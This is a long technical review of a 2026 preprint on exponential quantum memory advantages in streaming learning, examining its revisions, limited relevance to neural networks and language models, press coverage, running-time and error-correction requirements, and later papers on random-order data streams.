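In the abstract of the first version, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they "validate" the quantum advantages on real data. They changed this to "provide evidence for" in the current version. The headline numbers are the same, but the comparison behind them is now more thorough.

| | First version, April 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Method of shrinking the feature list | drops features that occur in few items | merges features at random |
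| Streaming methods in the comparison | a general estimate of one number per feature | feature hashing, sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss, AWM-Sketch and MISSION |
| Very slow classical algorithm with little memory | absent | present, but excluded from the tests |
| Number of samples | assumes enough for every method | same assumption, with a warning that the quantum machine probably needs more |

The change in the first row makes the classical comparison more realistic. Identifying rare words requires first counting every word, and those counts take as much memory as the weights, while feature hashing doesn't need them.

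The current appendix also explains that the quantum accuracy comes from solving the problems directly. The April appendix gave the qubit formula and the accuracy measures but not this explanation, which may be why some readers assumed that a computer had simulated the quantum algorithm. The first version already acknowledged that methods tuned to particular datasets were left for later work.

The most important addition is a warning that the memory savings probably require more samples. Zhao and colleagues now explicitly limit their claims about real data to memory.

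The revision came after the April publicity, and the abstract on Google's publications page still has the word "validate". By November, *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* was using the more cautious "numerical evidence" and limiting the comparison to the streaming methods tested.

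## What the result offers AI

The theorems cover solving linear equations, the least-squares support vector machine and principal component analysis. All three methods were widely used before deep learning became dominant in the 2010s. The theorems do not cover neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image generators. Zhao acknowledged on Quantum Frontiers that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

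Zhao and colleagues describe a general setting in which a machine receives samples one at a time and learns something about their source. One of their examples is predicting the next word in a sentence, which is what developers train language models to do, but they prove nothing about that task.

### Data that nobody can store

When data arrive faster than anyone can store them, a classical computer has to select what to keep from each item before it is clear what will matter. Zhao and colleagues mention particle colliders, sky surveys and single-cell sequencing as fields where the volume of data has become a bottleneck. Classical streaming methods save memory by keeping only selected information, but they lose accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can avoid this loss for some tasks.

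Zhao's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, where a quantum computer could learn from the many events that physicists now discard. Zhao argues that a classical machine without enough memory would extract a weaker signal from the same run, so physicists would have to repeat an expensive experiment many times.

This argument relies on the theorem for dynamic tasks. Each run of the experiment produces a new dataset, while the property physicists want to learn stays about the same. The quantum machine needs only a few runs if each is long enough, but a classical machine below the size threshold needs a superpolynomial number. At a collider, reducing the number of runs could matter far more than saving memory.

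However, the threshold for classification depends on the number of features, not on the volume of raw data. Zhao writes that classical machines would need huge data centers to store the raw data, but a streaming classifier can discard each event and keep only one weight per feature. If each event consists of 100 million detector readings, the weights take 400 megabytes at four bytes each, no matter how many petabytes of data the classifier processes. The theorem does not rule out a classical machine with that much memory.

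Physicists also choose which events to keep, so the discarded ones are mostly those that looked uninteresting. One paper that Zhao and colleagues cite uses "data scouting", in which the collider's CMS experiment saves a condensed record of each event so that it can keep more of them.

The collider example is stronger if the classifier must consider combinations of readings. A hundred million readings form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and storing one weight per pair would take 20 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a useful collider task needs that many features and also meets the theorem's conditions on the data.

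### 300 qubits and every atom in the universe

Zhao's blog post compares 300 logical qubits with a classical machine made of every atom in the observable universe. It does not show the calculation, but the comparison is probably based on the number of amplitudes. Three hundred qubits have 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom stored one number, the classical machine could not store all the amplitudes.

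In 2018, Lloyd made a similar comparison about how much data the qubits could encode. Quanta Magazine pointed out at the time that compact storage does not by itself make a computer faster. Zhao's comparison is a stronger claim because it is about completing a task, and the memory theorem supports it in principle.

Counting amplitudes underestimates the number of qubits, though, and the qubit formula from the real-data tests gives a better estimate. If a dataset has as many items as features, and no row or column has more than 30,000 nonzero entries, 300 logical qubits are enough for about 10⁴² features. A problem with 10⁸⁰ features would take 554 logical qubits. Both numbers are consistent with the preprint's more cautious phrase, "hundreds of logical qubits".

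The amount of data is a much bigger obstacle than the number of qubits. Even for the smaller problem, the machine would have to read at least about 10⁴² samples, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the age of the universe at a billion samples per second. Zhao calls the contrast "comical" and acknowledges that it would take a universe-sized dataset and running time. The comparison illustrates how fast the memory gap grows, but nobody could carry it out.

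### Training data already on disk

The memory advantage depends on discarding the samples, so it disappears when the data stay available. Companies that train language models usually keep the training text on disk and can reread it.

Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that older methods, such as a QROM circuit, can load a stored and indexed dataset using few qubits. Ten exact QROM queries to a million items take about ten million reads, while ten approximate queries by quantum oracle sketching take about 200 billion samples. QROM is therefore the better choice for data already on disk, although a classical computer can use the same disk.

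AI's memory problem mostly concerns the model. During training, the processors' memory has to hold the model's weights and the intermediate results of the calculation, while the text passes through in small batches, much like a stream. In the April newsletter *quantum advantage on classical data*, Hossein Sadeghi expected readers to connect the preprint with this shortage of memory on graphics processors, but warned that the result has no bearing on the memory requirements of deep learning or language models.

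The quantum method compresses a model in one sense, since it stores D weights in about log D qubits. But it finds those weights by solving a linear system, and no linear system gives the best weights of a neural network.

### Features that a network learns

A linear classifier that gives each word a weight cannot correctly label all four of these short film reviews: "good" and "not bad", which are positive, and "bad" and "not good", which are negative. The word "good" needs a positive weight and "bad" a negative one. The word "not" would then need a negative weight to make "not good" negative, but a positive weight to make "not bad" positive.

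One solution is to add a feature for every pair of words. The classifier can then give the pair "not" and "good" its own negative weight. The theorems still apply because the method is linear in the longer list of features. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about 5 billion pairs, whose weights would take 20 gigabytes. The quantum machine for the IMDb reviews would grow only from 54 to 86 logical qubits, according to the formula from the tests.

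But most of those pairs never occur. If each of the 50,000 reviews has 100 different words, each review contains 4,950 pairs, so the whole dataset has at most about 250 million different pairs. All other pairs get a weight of zero, so only the weights of the pairs that occur need storing. They fit in about a gigabyte, plus space to record which pairs they are. Using longer combinations of words would make the list grow quickly, but each combination would also occur less often, leaving fewer examples to learn from.

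A neural network avoids the long list by learning which combinations matter. Each layer uses a nonlinear function to compute new features from the previous layer's features. In a large language model, these features can depend on the meaning of a whole passage. The theorems treat the features as given, so they do not address how a network learns them.

People still train linear classifiers on features that a neural network has already learned, for example to sort documents. The quantum method seems poorly suited to this task because the network typically describes each document with a few thousand numbers, most of them not zero. The data are therefore not sparse, and 4,096 weights take only 16 kilobytes, which leaves little memory to save.

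Training the network itself on a quantum computer would be harder. Training takes many small steps, and each starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If a quantum machine kept the weights only as a quantum state and needed one query per step, 100,000 steps would take 10 billion times as many samples as one step, because the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. Writing down the weights after each step would avoid this but lose the memory saving. A method designed for neural networks might need fewer samples.

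Zhao and colleagues suggest adding trainable components to quantum oracle sketching or combining it with classical processing. They also expect similar advantages in differential equations, large-scale optimization and signal processing. Two follow-up papers from autumn 2026 took other directions. Markidis used the method to compare DNA sequences, and Voronova adapted its phase rotations to a streaming problem, but neither paper extends the method to neural networks.

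Zhao compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on support vector machines and statistical theory because they lacked the computing power for large-scale trial and error. Zhao hopes that large error-corrected quantum computers will make that kind of experimentation possible for quantum AI. Sadeghi calls this an analogy rather than evidence. The comparison is a reasonable argument for building the machines and experimenting, but it gives no particular reason to expect a quantum counterpart of deep learning to work.

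### Press coverage and outside comment

Some of the April coverage was careful. The Quantum Insider reported that the results came from proofs and simulations, that the saving was in memory, and that the time needed to process so many samples could cancel some of the practical gain.

Other outlets claimed more than the evidence supported. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Computers Cut Data Analysis Size* described machine learning on classical data as an area where quantum computers now "demonstrably outperform" classical ones, but nobody had run the algorithm on a quantum computer. The same article compared the method favorably with "any classical machine", although a classical machine with enough memory can do the same tasks. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Classical Data Limits Quantum Computing’s Broad Impact* said that the field had "moved beyond theoretical promise".

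Quantum Computing Report repeated the 300-qubit comparison without mentioning the dataset or the running time. It also described the comparison as one of "memory capacity", which is misleading given Holevo's bound.

New Scientist covered the preprint on April 20. Its summary, which appears on Ground News' *We might finally know how to use quantum computers to boost AI* (2026), suggested that quantum computers may offer real advantages for machine learning "in the near future". Zhao is also optimistic about the hardware and argues that these applications will probably arrive before code-breaking. The best estimate at the time was that code-breaking would need a thousand logical qubits. But a demonstration with 60 logical qubits might not be useful, because the datasets in the tests fit on a phone.

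Developments Today's *A long-running debate over quantum machine learning has shifted*, a summary of the New Scientist article, presented the work as a foundation rather than a finished product. It attributed the progress to loading data in smaller batches but did not explain that the proven advantage is in memory, so a reader could easily expect faster AI.

Before the preprint appeared, Filippo Vicentini predicted in Polytechnique Insights' *Quantum computing and AI* that quantum computing would not advance AI, because quantum computers suit problems with little input and output but a lot of processing in between. The preprint partly answers this objection by showing that a quantum computer can save memory when it processes a very large input, but most of the running time still goes into reading the data.

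Nathan Killoran, head of software at the quantum computing company Xanadu, raised a different problem in Scientific American in 2024. He said that quantum computers will take many years to grow, and that classical machine learning, which has far more funding, will keep improving in the meantime. He was discussing quantum versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but the point also applies to the memory savings measured on real data. Better classical streaming methods could shrink those savings.

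A few months before the preprint, two of its authors, Babbush and McClean, helped write *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), a cautious assessment of the field. According to Sadeghi's newsletter, its authors knew of no promising real-world use of the 2008 linear-systems algorithm with a better than quadratic speedup, despite the algorithm's more than 4,000 citations. The preprint does not provide one either, because it offers no speed advantage over classical machines with enough memory. The 2025 article also divided the path from a quantum algorithm to a practical application into five stages. Sadeghi places the preprint between the first and the second, because its method still has to compete with classical methods tuned to particular datasets and run on actual hardware.

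## Running time and hardware, as assessed by late 2026

The quantum machine saves memory but not time, because it must read at least about N samples, regardless of how few qubits it has. Zhao and colleagues put the total at Õ(N) steps, with the steps per sample growing only as a power of log N. A classical computer with room for N numbers needs about as many steps, and it may finish sooner because classical gates are faster. The quantum machine is superpolynomially faster only when compared with the best known classical methods limited to O(N^0.99) memory.

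Zhao and colleagues argue that in some applications, the rate at which data arrive limits the running time. If a detector delivers one sample per millisecond, a quantum computer that processes each sample within a millisecond finishes when the data stop arriving. A faster classical machine would have to wait for the same samples. The argument applies only to live sources that the quantum computer can keep up with, not to stored data such as film reviews on a disk.

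Zhao and colleagues also note that most of the gates commute, meaning their order does not matter, so a computer might apply many of them at once. They leave the design to future work. One known technique is to copy the item number into k registers, so that all k hold the same value in every term of the superposition. The machine simultaneously applies a different sample's rotation to each register, then undoes the copying. The phases add up as if the rotations had happened one after another.

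This speedup requires more qubits. One register for the IMDb reviews has 18 qubits, so processing a thousand samples at once would take about 18,000 logical qubits. The best streaming methods in the tests store little more than 10,000 numbers, so the memory saving would disappear. With a trillion items and a trillion features, a thousand registers would take about 42,000 qubits, still far fewer than a trillion weights. The technique also works only within a single query, because the operations between queries do not commute with the rotations.

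### How long 50,000 reviews could take

For a review with a margin of 10⁻⁴, each run of the Hadamard test is right only about 50.005% of the time, so the test needs on the order of 10⁸ runs. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues say this amounts to about 10⁸ passes over the data and concede that classical streaming methods probably need far fewer.

Making 10⁸ passes over 50,000 reviews requires 5 × 10¹² samples. The table shows how long that would take at two assumed speeds, and the times for larger margins.

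| Margin | Passes over the data | At 1 microsecond per sample | At 1 millisecond per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 58 days | 158 years |

The classical streaming methods that Zhao and colleagues trained step by step converged after tens of passes over the data. For 50,000 reviews, that is a few million samples, which would take a few seconds at one microsecond per sample. The trained model can then label any number of reviews.

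The table assumes that each run needs only one pass, far fewer than the number the theory guarantees is enough. To detect such a small margin reliably, the error of the sketched queries must also stay below about 10⁻⁴. The proven bound for a single phase query is then about 10¹⁰ samples, or 200,000 passes. Repeating that query 10⁸ times would take 10¹⁸ samples, or about 32,000 years at one microsecond per sample.

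Zhao and colleagues consider such calculations too pessimistic. The calculations combine a worst-case bound for each stage of the algorithm, but an imprecise circuit can still give the right label.

This is a good reason to expect fewer samples per query, but it does not reduce the number of runs for a review with a tiny margin, because even a perfect circuit would give an answer barely better than a coin toss. Amplitude estimation would replace the 10⁸ runs with about 10⁴ uses of the circuit in a single long computation. But the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries, so the machine would still need about 10⁸ times as many samples as for one query. Reviews far from the boundary are much more promising.

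### Markidis's test on DNA sequences

Markidis's September 2026 study on matching related DNA sequences gives some evidence of how precise the queries have to be. Each sequence had 512 letters, and each letter had a 5% chance of differing from the parent sequence.

There are 256 possible four-letter fragments of DNA. Markidis represented each sequence by a quantum state with one amplitude per fragment, and the phase of each amplitude depends on how often that fragment occurs in the sequence. Sequences with similar fragment frequencies have states with a large overlap. Each sample consists of a randomly chosen sequence and a random fragment from it, and slightly turns the phase for that fragment in that sequence's state, so there is no need to count the fragments first.

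In the versions with several queries, a fixed Hadamard transform mixed the amplitudes after each query. The total number of samples stayed the same, so each query got a smaller share. The last column gives the error in the full table of similarities between sequences.

| Queries | Right matches with 8,192 samples | With 16,384 | With 32,768 | Error with 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | over 98% | 100% | 0.05% |
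| 2 | 81–83% | over 98% | 100% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 81–83% | over 98% | 100% | 0.39% |
| 8 | 81–83% | over 98% | 100% | 1.5% |

With two or more queries, doubling the number of queries (Q) roughly quadrupled the error, and doubling the number of samples (M) halved it. The error was therefore roughly proportional to Q²/M, consistent with the preprint's formula for the number of samples, NQ²/ε. With eight queries, every match was correct, although the similarities were off by 1.5%.

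### A million gates for 1,024 samples

Markidis estimated the size of the circuits separately, using eight shorter sequences and three-letter fragments. That gives 512 combinations of sequence and fragment, which fit in nine qubits. For 1,024 samples, the circuit was about 1.09 million gates deep and contained about 1.04 million two-qubit gates.

The circuit has 1.04 million two-qubit gates, or about a thousand per sample. The number is high because each rotation must single out one of 512 combinations, which involves all nine qubits, and because the circuit was compiled for a device where qubits on a line interact only with their neighbours. Spare qubits and more connections would probably shorten it considerably, since the number of basic operations per sample should grow only in proportion to log N. But even a hundred gates per sample would be too many for today's devices without error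 correction. If one two-qubit gate in 550 fails, as on a recent IBM processor, this circuit would contain about 1,900 errors.

Markidis shortened the circuits by adding up repeated rotations of the same phase on a classical computer. With one query, the 1,024 samples contained only 393 different combinations, so the number of two-qubit gates fell to 398,000. With eight queries, the saving was only about 12%, because each query had 128 samples with few repeats, and rotations from different queries cannot be merged because Hadamard transforms separate them.

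Adding up the turns in advance removes the memory advantage because the classical computer has to store the totals. With enough samples from a million reviews, it would have to store about a million totals, and later a list of gates of similar length. The lower bound doesn't apply to a classical machine with that much memory, which could solve the task directly.

To keep the advantage, the quantum computer must receive samples while running and use each one to choose the next gate. According to Markidis, most current quantum computers instead run batches of circuits that users submit in advance. Some programming languages now allow a running circuit to call a classical program, but the hardware must also accept new data fast enough. The 2025 Hidden Matching experiment on Quantinuum's Helios computer did this on a small scale.

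The qubits must also hold their state until the stream ends. Without error correction, the computation, including any wait for samples, must finish well before they lose that state. An error-corrected machine can run longer if few errors remain uncorrected.

### What IBM and the University of Chicago did with 70 qubits

On July 30, 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on 70 logical qubits. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and the whole experiment took about 15 minutes. The task was to produce random bit strings with the probabilities the circuit determines. This task has no direct use but can be very hard for a classical computer.

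The circuit started as a random Clifford circuit, which classical computers can simulate efficiently. The researchers then inserted T gates, which are outside the Clifford set and make simulation much harder. Extra qubits checked for errors during the computation, and the researchers discarded every run in which a check failed rather than correcting the errors.

Manabe, Gu and Pan soon simulated the original circuit on classical hardware, calculating the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37.3 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). They estimated that producing samples of the same quality as the quantum computer's would take 10.6 minutes.

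Simulating all 70 qubits forward in time would require storing 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. But the qubits formed a line, with only about 35 operations connecting each qubit to the next, so Manabe and colleagues worked along the line from one end to the other. This required storing only about 2³⁵ numbers at a time, or 256 gigabytes. The calculation disproved the claim that the task was out of reach for classical computers, but it also confirmed that the quantum computer had run the circuit about as accurately as IBM had estimated.

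IBM and the University of Chicago then repeated the experiment with 64 qubits in a ring. Dividing a ring in two takes two cuts, so the shortcut no longer works. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), lists Manabe and colleagues among its authors. It reports that the new circuit is beyond the simulation methods examined, but leaves open the possibility that better methods will change this.

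The new circuit used 76 physical qubits, 12 of them for the checks. Discarding faulty runs reduced the gates' effective error rate about tenfold, to 2 in 10,000. But only about 4 in 10,000 runs passed every check, so the computer needed roughly 3.6 million runs to obtain 1,389 results.

This method does not work for the long computations that quantum oracle sketching requires. If a circuit were ten times as long and had errors at the same rate, only about one run in 10³⁴ would pass. For longer circuits, the computer has to correct errors and continue.

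The experiment also did not have to handle live data. The researchers chose every gate before a run started, and each run took about a quarter of a millisecond, judging by the total time. A run of quantum oracle sketching would have to last for millions of samples or more, and each sample would determine a gate.

On IBM's physical qubits, a T gate only changes how the control electronics track a phase, so it adds almost no error, but on most error-corrected qubits it requires a carefully prepared extra state. Quantum oracle sketching needs T gates for nearly every sample, both to single out an item and to turn its phase by a small angle.

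### Logical error rates by the end of 2026

Machines that correct errors have far fewer logical qubits. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported the lowest logical error rate so far (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, 2026). The researchers stored one logical qubit on Helios, checked it for errors 20 times and then read it out. They did this with three sizes of code.

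| Physical qubits for one logical qubit | Runs that failed | Error rate per round of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Each larger code reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12. This result matters most because it suggests that still larger codes could reach much lower rates. The lowest rate, 5 errors per million rounds, is uncertain because it is based on only three failures.

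A month earlier, Quantinuum had reported about 5 errors per 100,000 rounds with a different code in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026). According to a company announcement in *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x* (Thailand Business News), the October rate is also about 100 times lower than Google's result, the best published on other types of hardware. The announcement gives 2029 as Quantinuum's target for a fault-tolerant computer, one that keeps errors under control throughout a long computation.

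In *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026), Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, described the record as "up to a million operations with five errors". These operations were rounds of checks on a stored qubit, and no run had more than 20 of them, so the figure does not mean that Helios ran a long program.

Lavasani and colleagues tested computation separately, with random Clifford gates on two logical qubits. The error rate was about 7 per 100,000 gates with the middle-sized code, and Helios has too few qubits to run this test with the largest one. They have not yet shown that they can prepare the extra states that T gates need with similarly low error rates. They also worked out the corrections after the experiment, whereas T gates require corrections while the computer is running. Their tests suggest that available decoding programs are fast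 enough to work out corrections during a run.

Counts of logical qubits can be misleading because the level of protection varies so much. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* reports entangling 94 logical qubits on Helios, but with only error detection. The same machine has room for only one logical qubit with the largest code in the October experiment. Helios can therefore provide more than 60 logical qubits with error detection, but not 60 that could survive a long stream of data.

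### What a single query would take

The October results allow a rough estimate of the error rate needed for the IMDb reviews. Sketching one phase query with an error of 0.01 takes up to about 10⁸ samples. If each sample takes 20 rounds of error correction and the machine has 54 logical qubits, the qubits go through about 10¹¹ rounds in total, so the error rate per logical qubit per round has to be well below 1 in 10¹¹.

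If each larger code continues to reduce errors by a factor of 12, a code with about 660 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough. The machine would then need about 36,000 physical qubits, plus those that prepare the T gates, whereas Helios has 98.

Speed would also be a problem. Lavasani and colleagues report that their fastest decoders take a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time the round itself takes, so a round on Helios takes several milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per round, sketching that single query would take about four months. Superconducting computers, such as IBM's, run much faster, but their published logical error rates are higher.

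### Compared with code-breaking

Zhao cites a thousand logical qubits for code-breaking, nearly 20 times as many as the IMDb task needs, but the number of gates also matters.

In the elliptic-curve attack discussed earlier, each addition takes more than 8 million of the most resource-intensive gates. Breaking a 256-bit key takes about 30 additions, or roughly 250 million such gates. For the IMDb reviews, singling out one of 50,000 items takes about 15 Toffoli gates per sample, so the 10⁸ samples for one query take about 1.5 billion. Labelling a review takes many queries and many runs.

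By this rough count, classifying a film review needs far fewer logical qubits than breaking the key, but many more reliable gates. Computers with 60 logical qubits might therefore exist long before they can run the method on a dataset this size, unless the method needs far fewer samples than the proven bounds.

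## When quantum memory helps with data in random order, autumn 2026

Two papers from October 2026 show that a small quantum memory can still have an advantage when data arrive in random order, though only for certain problems. This had been unclear because most earlier proofs of exponential memory savings fail for data in random order, and the preprint's proof needs samples that come in long blocks of the same kind.

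### Four ways to read a stream

Voronova compared four settings, combining classical or quantum memory with items that arrive in adversarial or uniformly random order. An adversarial order is chosen to make the task as hard as possible. In every setting the machine reads the stream once.

Earlier results suggested that quantum memory and random order are substitutes. Either one is enough to approximate Max-DiCut with a small memory, at least at the accuracy known algorithms reach, and nobody had found a problem where both together helped far more than one alone. Voronova showed that every other combination occurs too.

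| Problem | Classical, adversarial | Quantum, adversarial | Classical, random | Quantum, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Matching, yes-or-no version | large | small | small | small |
| Short cycles in a graph | large | large | small | small |
| Optimal Polynomial Intersection, random inputs | large | small | large | small |
| Replenishable Hidden Matching | large | large | large | small |
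| Long cycles in a graph | large | large | large | large |

Memory is "small" if it grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, and "large" if it grows at least as a fixed power of the input size. In the adversarial order for replenishable Hidden Matching, all the data come before the questions.

### Rebuilding the state from new data

Voronova designed replenishable Hidden Matching to need both resources. As in the original problem, there are N hidden bits, and each request specifies a matching, for which the machine must report the parity of any one pair. But m requests are scattered through the stream, with m at most √N, and the machine has to answer each one before the next item arrives. Each hidden bit also appears 10,000m² times.

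The quantum machine can use a phase state to answer only one request, because the measurement destroys the state. It therefore keeps building new states from incoming bits, using the same small rotations as quantum oracle sketching. It divides the data into 100m batches, so that each bit appears about 100m times per batch. While it builds new states from one batch, it answers requests with states from the previous batch.

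With a million hidden bits and 1,000 requests, there are 100,000 batches, so a batch contains 0.01 requests on average and very rarely more than three. The proof calls for keeping 20 log m states ready, or 200 in this example, but its formula for crowded batches implies that three would be enough. Three finished states and three under construction take 120 qubits, plus a few dozen classical bits for counting. The probability that all 1,000 answers are right is then more than 85%.

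The first request is already an ordinary Hidden Matching problem, so a classical machine needs Ω(√N) bits of memory, no matter how often the data have repeated. Being able to read its memory any number of times does not lower this bound. The quantum machine needs O(log N log m) qubits.

For a million hidden bits, the proven classical minimum is only 166 bits, about the same as the quantum machine's total. For 10¹² hidden bits and a million requests, the classical minimum is about 167,000 bits and the quantum machine uses 400 qubits with five states in each set, but the stream would have 10²⁸ items.

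If all the data come first, no later data can be used to rebuild the state, so the memory must be enough for all m answers. Voronova proved that this takes at least m/2 − 1 qubits. When m is √N, a classical machine can do the same task with about as much memory, up to logarithmic factors.

The rule that the machine must answer at once is essential. Without it, a classical machine could choose one pair from the matching and wait for its two bits to arrive. The rule also makes the problem impossible when the order is fully adversarial, because a request could arrive before any data.

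In the preprint's stream, each sample is an independent draw. Here a fixed collection of items arrives in shuffled order, so a bit that appears too often in one batch appears slightly less often in the others. The errors of different batches are therefore related, but the proof allows for this by adding up the chances of a wrong answer. The machine in the preprint can also time its queries and wait for a fresh batch, while here a finished state has to be available whenever a request might come.

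The problem is artificial, but answering a request is equivalent to drawing a random entry from the solution of a very simple least-squares regression, with larger entries more likely to be drawn. The lower bounds therefore also apply to machines that repeatedly sample from regression solutions, whereas the quantum algorithm handles only the regressions that come from matchings.

### How many answers one quantum message can give

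The bound of m/2 − 1 qubits rests on a more general result about messages. *Consumable Data via Quantum Communication* (Gilboa, Jain and McClean, 2024) starts from the problem that sellers of classical data struggle to charge for each use, because buyers can copy and reuse the data without limit. A quantum state that each use destroys would behave more like an ordinary good.

Gilboa and colleagues asked how long Alice's message must be if Bob has m matchings and needs an answer for each. Sending m copies of the phase state takes about m log N qubits. They proved that at least about √m qubits are necessary and conjectured that the number needed grows in proportion to m. A classical message of about √N log m bits works for all m matchings, because Bob can reread it.

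Their proof relies on counting independent facts. Each right answer gives the parity of the bits at two positions, and some parities follow from others. If Bob knows the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the parity of bits 2 and 3, he can work out the parity of bits 1 and 3. Ten positions form 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen parities determine all 45. Bob might therefore give many answers that contain few independent facts, in which case Holevo's bound requires only a short message.

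Voronova showed that random matchings prevent this. If the matchings arrive one at a time, then after t − 1 answers Bob can work out the parity of at most t(t − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and a new random matching rarely contains one of those pairs. With a million bits and 1,000 requests, at most 167 answers are redundant on average, so at least 833 are independent. A protocol that is allowed to fail a third of the time still needs at least 499 qubits.

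This settles the conjecture for up to √N requests when they arrive one at a time, and for slightly fewer when Bob sees them all in advance. The matchings have to vary, because if they were all the same, Bob could measure once and repeat his answer.

Some quantum advantages lack this property. Gilboa and colleagues point out that for yes-or-no questions, the message needs to grow only as a power of log m, because Bob can estimate many probabilities from the same copies. The classifier in the preprint similarly labels many reviews from one classical shadow. Such methods would need far more copies for Hidden Matching, where each measurement has N possible outcomes.

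### A random function in random order

Voronova's problem still has a special structure, with repeated data and urgent requests. In *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) found a saving for an unstructured stream that lists the values of a random function in random order, each exactly once.

The main example is Code Intersection, a problem that Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had introduced. An error-correcting code is a list of permitted words, any two of which differ in many places. For each position in a word and each possible letter, a coin toss decides whether that letter is good or bad there. The stream reveals these results one by one, and the machine has to output a permitted word whose n letters are all good. Any given permitted word qualifies with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, but the code is so large that exponentially many words qualify.

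The quantum algorithm makes all its queries at the start, and they consist of operations that can be applied in any order, so the quantum computer can apply each operation when the corresponding data item arrives. Because each item arrives exactly once, the computer doesn't need the small rotations used in quantum oracle sketching. It uses poly(n) qubits, while a classical computer needs at least exp(n^c) bits for some constant c > 0.

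The usual argument with Alice and Bob cannot prove this. Halfway through the stream, the results so far very probably include a complete solution, so Alice could answer without sending Bob anything. A machine with little memory cannot do the same because it no longer stores most of what it read. Bouland and colleagues tracked the memory item by item and proved a limit on how much certainty its contents can give about any word. The proof relies on the fact that, in this code, a small set of stored letters can cover a large part of only a few permitted words. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the first sketch of the proof, which the three researchers then simplified and checked.

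The stream is exponentially longer than n, so the gap looks smaller relative to the amount of data. The second example, Optimal Polynomial Intersection, avoids this weakness. Each of n points has a random set of permitted values, which contains about half of all values. The machine must find a polynomial of degree less than d that takes a permitted value at as many points as possible. An arbitrary polynomial does so at about half of the points.

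An algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry reaches n/2 + √(dn)/8 points with O(d log n) qubits. Any classical streaming machine that does as well needs Ω(n) bits. For n = 4,095 and d = 70, a size considered in earlier work on the algorithm, the target is 2,115 points, or 51.6% of n. The memory saving becomes exponential if d grows only as (log n)². Bouland and colleagues stress that their bound applies to streaming and not to the original optimization problem, where a classical computer can access all the data.

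Both results are for random inputs, and the quantum algorithm's success rate is an average over them. The concurrent paper *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting* (Wu and Yang, 2026) studies the same algorithm for streams in the worst order, where the classical machine may read the data many times.

### Long cycles, where neither resource helps

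Voronova also proved that some problems stay hard even when the machine has quantum memory and the data arrives in random order. In the Noisy Gap Cycle problem, which Sepehr Assadi and Janani Sundaresan introduced in 2023, the stream lists the edges of a graph with n points. Half of the points lie on paths that are only a distraction. The others form either cycles of length k or cycles of length 2k, and the machine has to decide which. If k is at least 1,600 log n, this takes Ω(n) qubits.

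The hard graphs contain pairs of paths that run side by side through many blocks. In each block, a hidden bit determines whether the two paths cross. Joining the ends gives two short cycles if the number of crossings is even and one long cycle if it is odd. The answer is therefore the parity of many bits, one from each block, and the data showing which bits matter may arrive only after the bits themselves. Hidden Matching requires the parity of only two bits, which a phase state can provide, but a short quantum message reveals almost nothing about the parity of so many.

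Assadi and Sundaresan had already proved the classical version and used reductions to apply it to more familiar graph problems. The same reductions work for quantum machines. They cover estimating the number of connected components, the size of the largest matching or independent set, and the weight of a minimum spanning tree, and generating random walks. For example, a single method that can estimate the number of components to within εn for every ε needs memory that grows exponentially in 1/ε.

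These bounds do not rule out a small machine at a fixed accuracy such as 1%, because the proof lets ε shrink as 1/log n. The constant in the bounds is also tiny. For the cycle problem, they require roughly one qubit for every 82 million points, so a graph with a billion points would provably need only 12 or 13 qubits.

Small changes to the problem make it easy in random order, even for classical machines. If every edge appears 2k times, a classical machine with O(log n) bits can follow one cycle from edge to edge until it closes. If all copies of an edge arrive together, even a quantum machine needs Ω(n) qubits, although the stream contains the same items. Short cycles are also easy in random order, because a classical machine can estimate the number of components, which differs between the two kinds of graph. In adversarial order, cycles of length eight require a quantum memory of at least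 about √n.

### Sensors whose neighbours become known later

In some applications, the data may arrive before the questions for practical reasons. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation*, which Burhan Gülbahar of Yaşar University in İzmir posted in November 2026, bases a new use of quantum oracle sketching on this idea.

Suppose each of N sensors has four yes-or-no readings and counts as positive if at least three are yes. The sensors repeatedly broadcast single readings in random order, then erase them. Aerial images show which sensors are neighbours only after the readings are erased. The task is to estimate how often neighbours disagree, since frequent disagreement may indicate a fault.

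The quantum receiver keeps several copies of a phase state with one amplitude per sensor. The sign of each amplitude depends on all four readings, which never arrive together, so the receiver uses small rotations to write them into four extra qubits, in superposition over all sensors. It flips the sign wherever at least three readings are yes and then uses a second batch of broadcasts to erase the readings. Once the map of neighbours arrives, each copy reveals at most whether one random pair agrees. The number of copies depends on the required accuracy but not on N.

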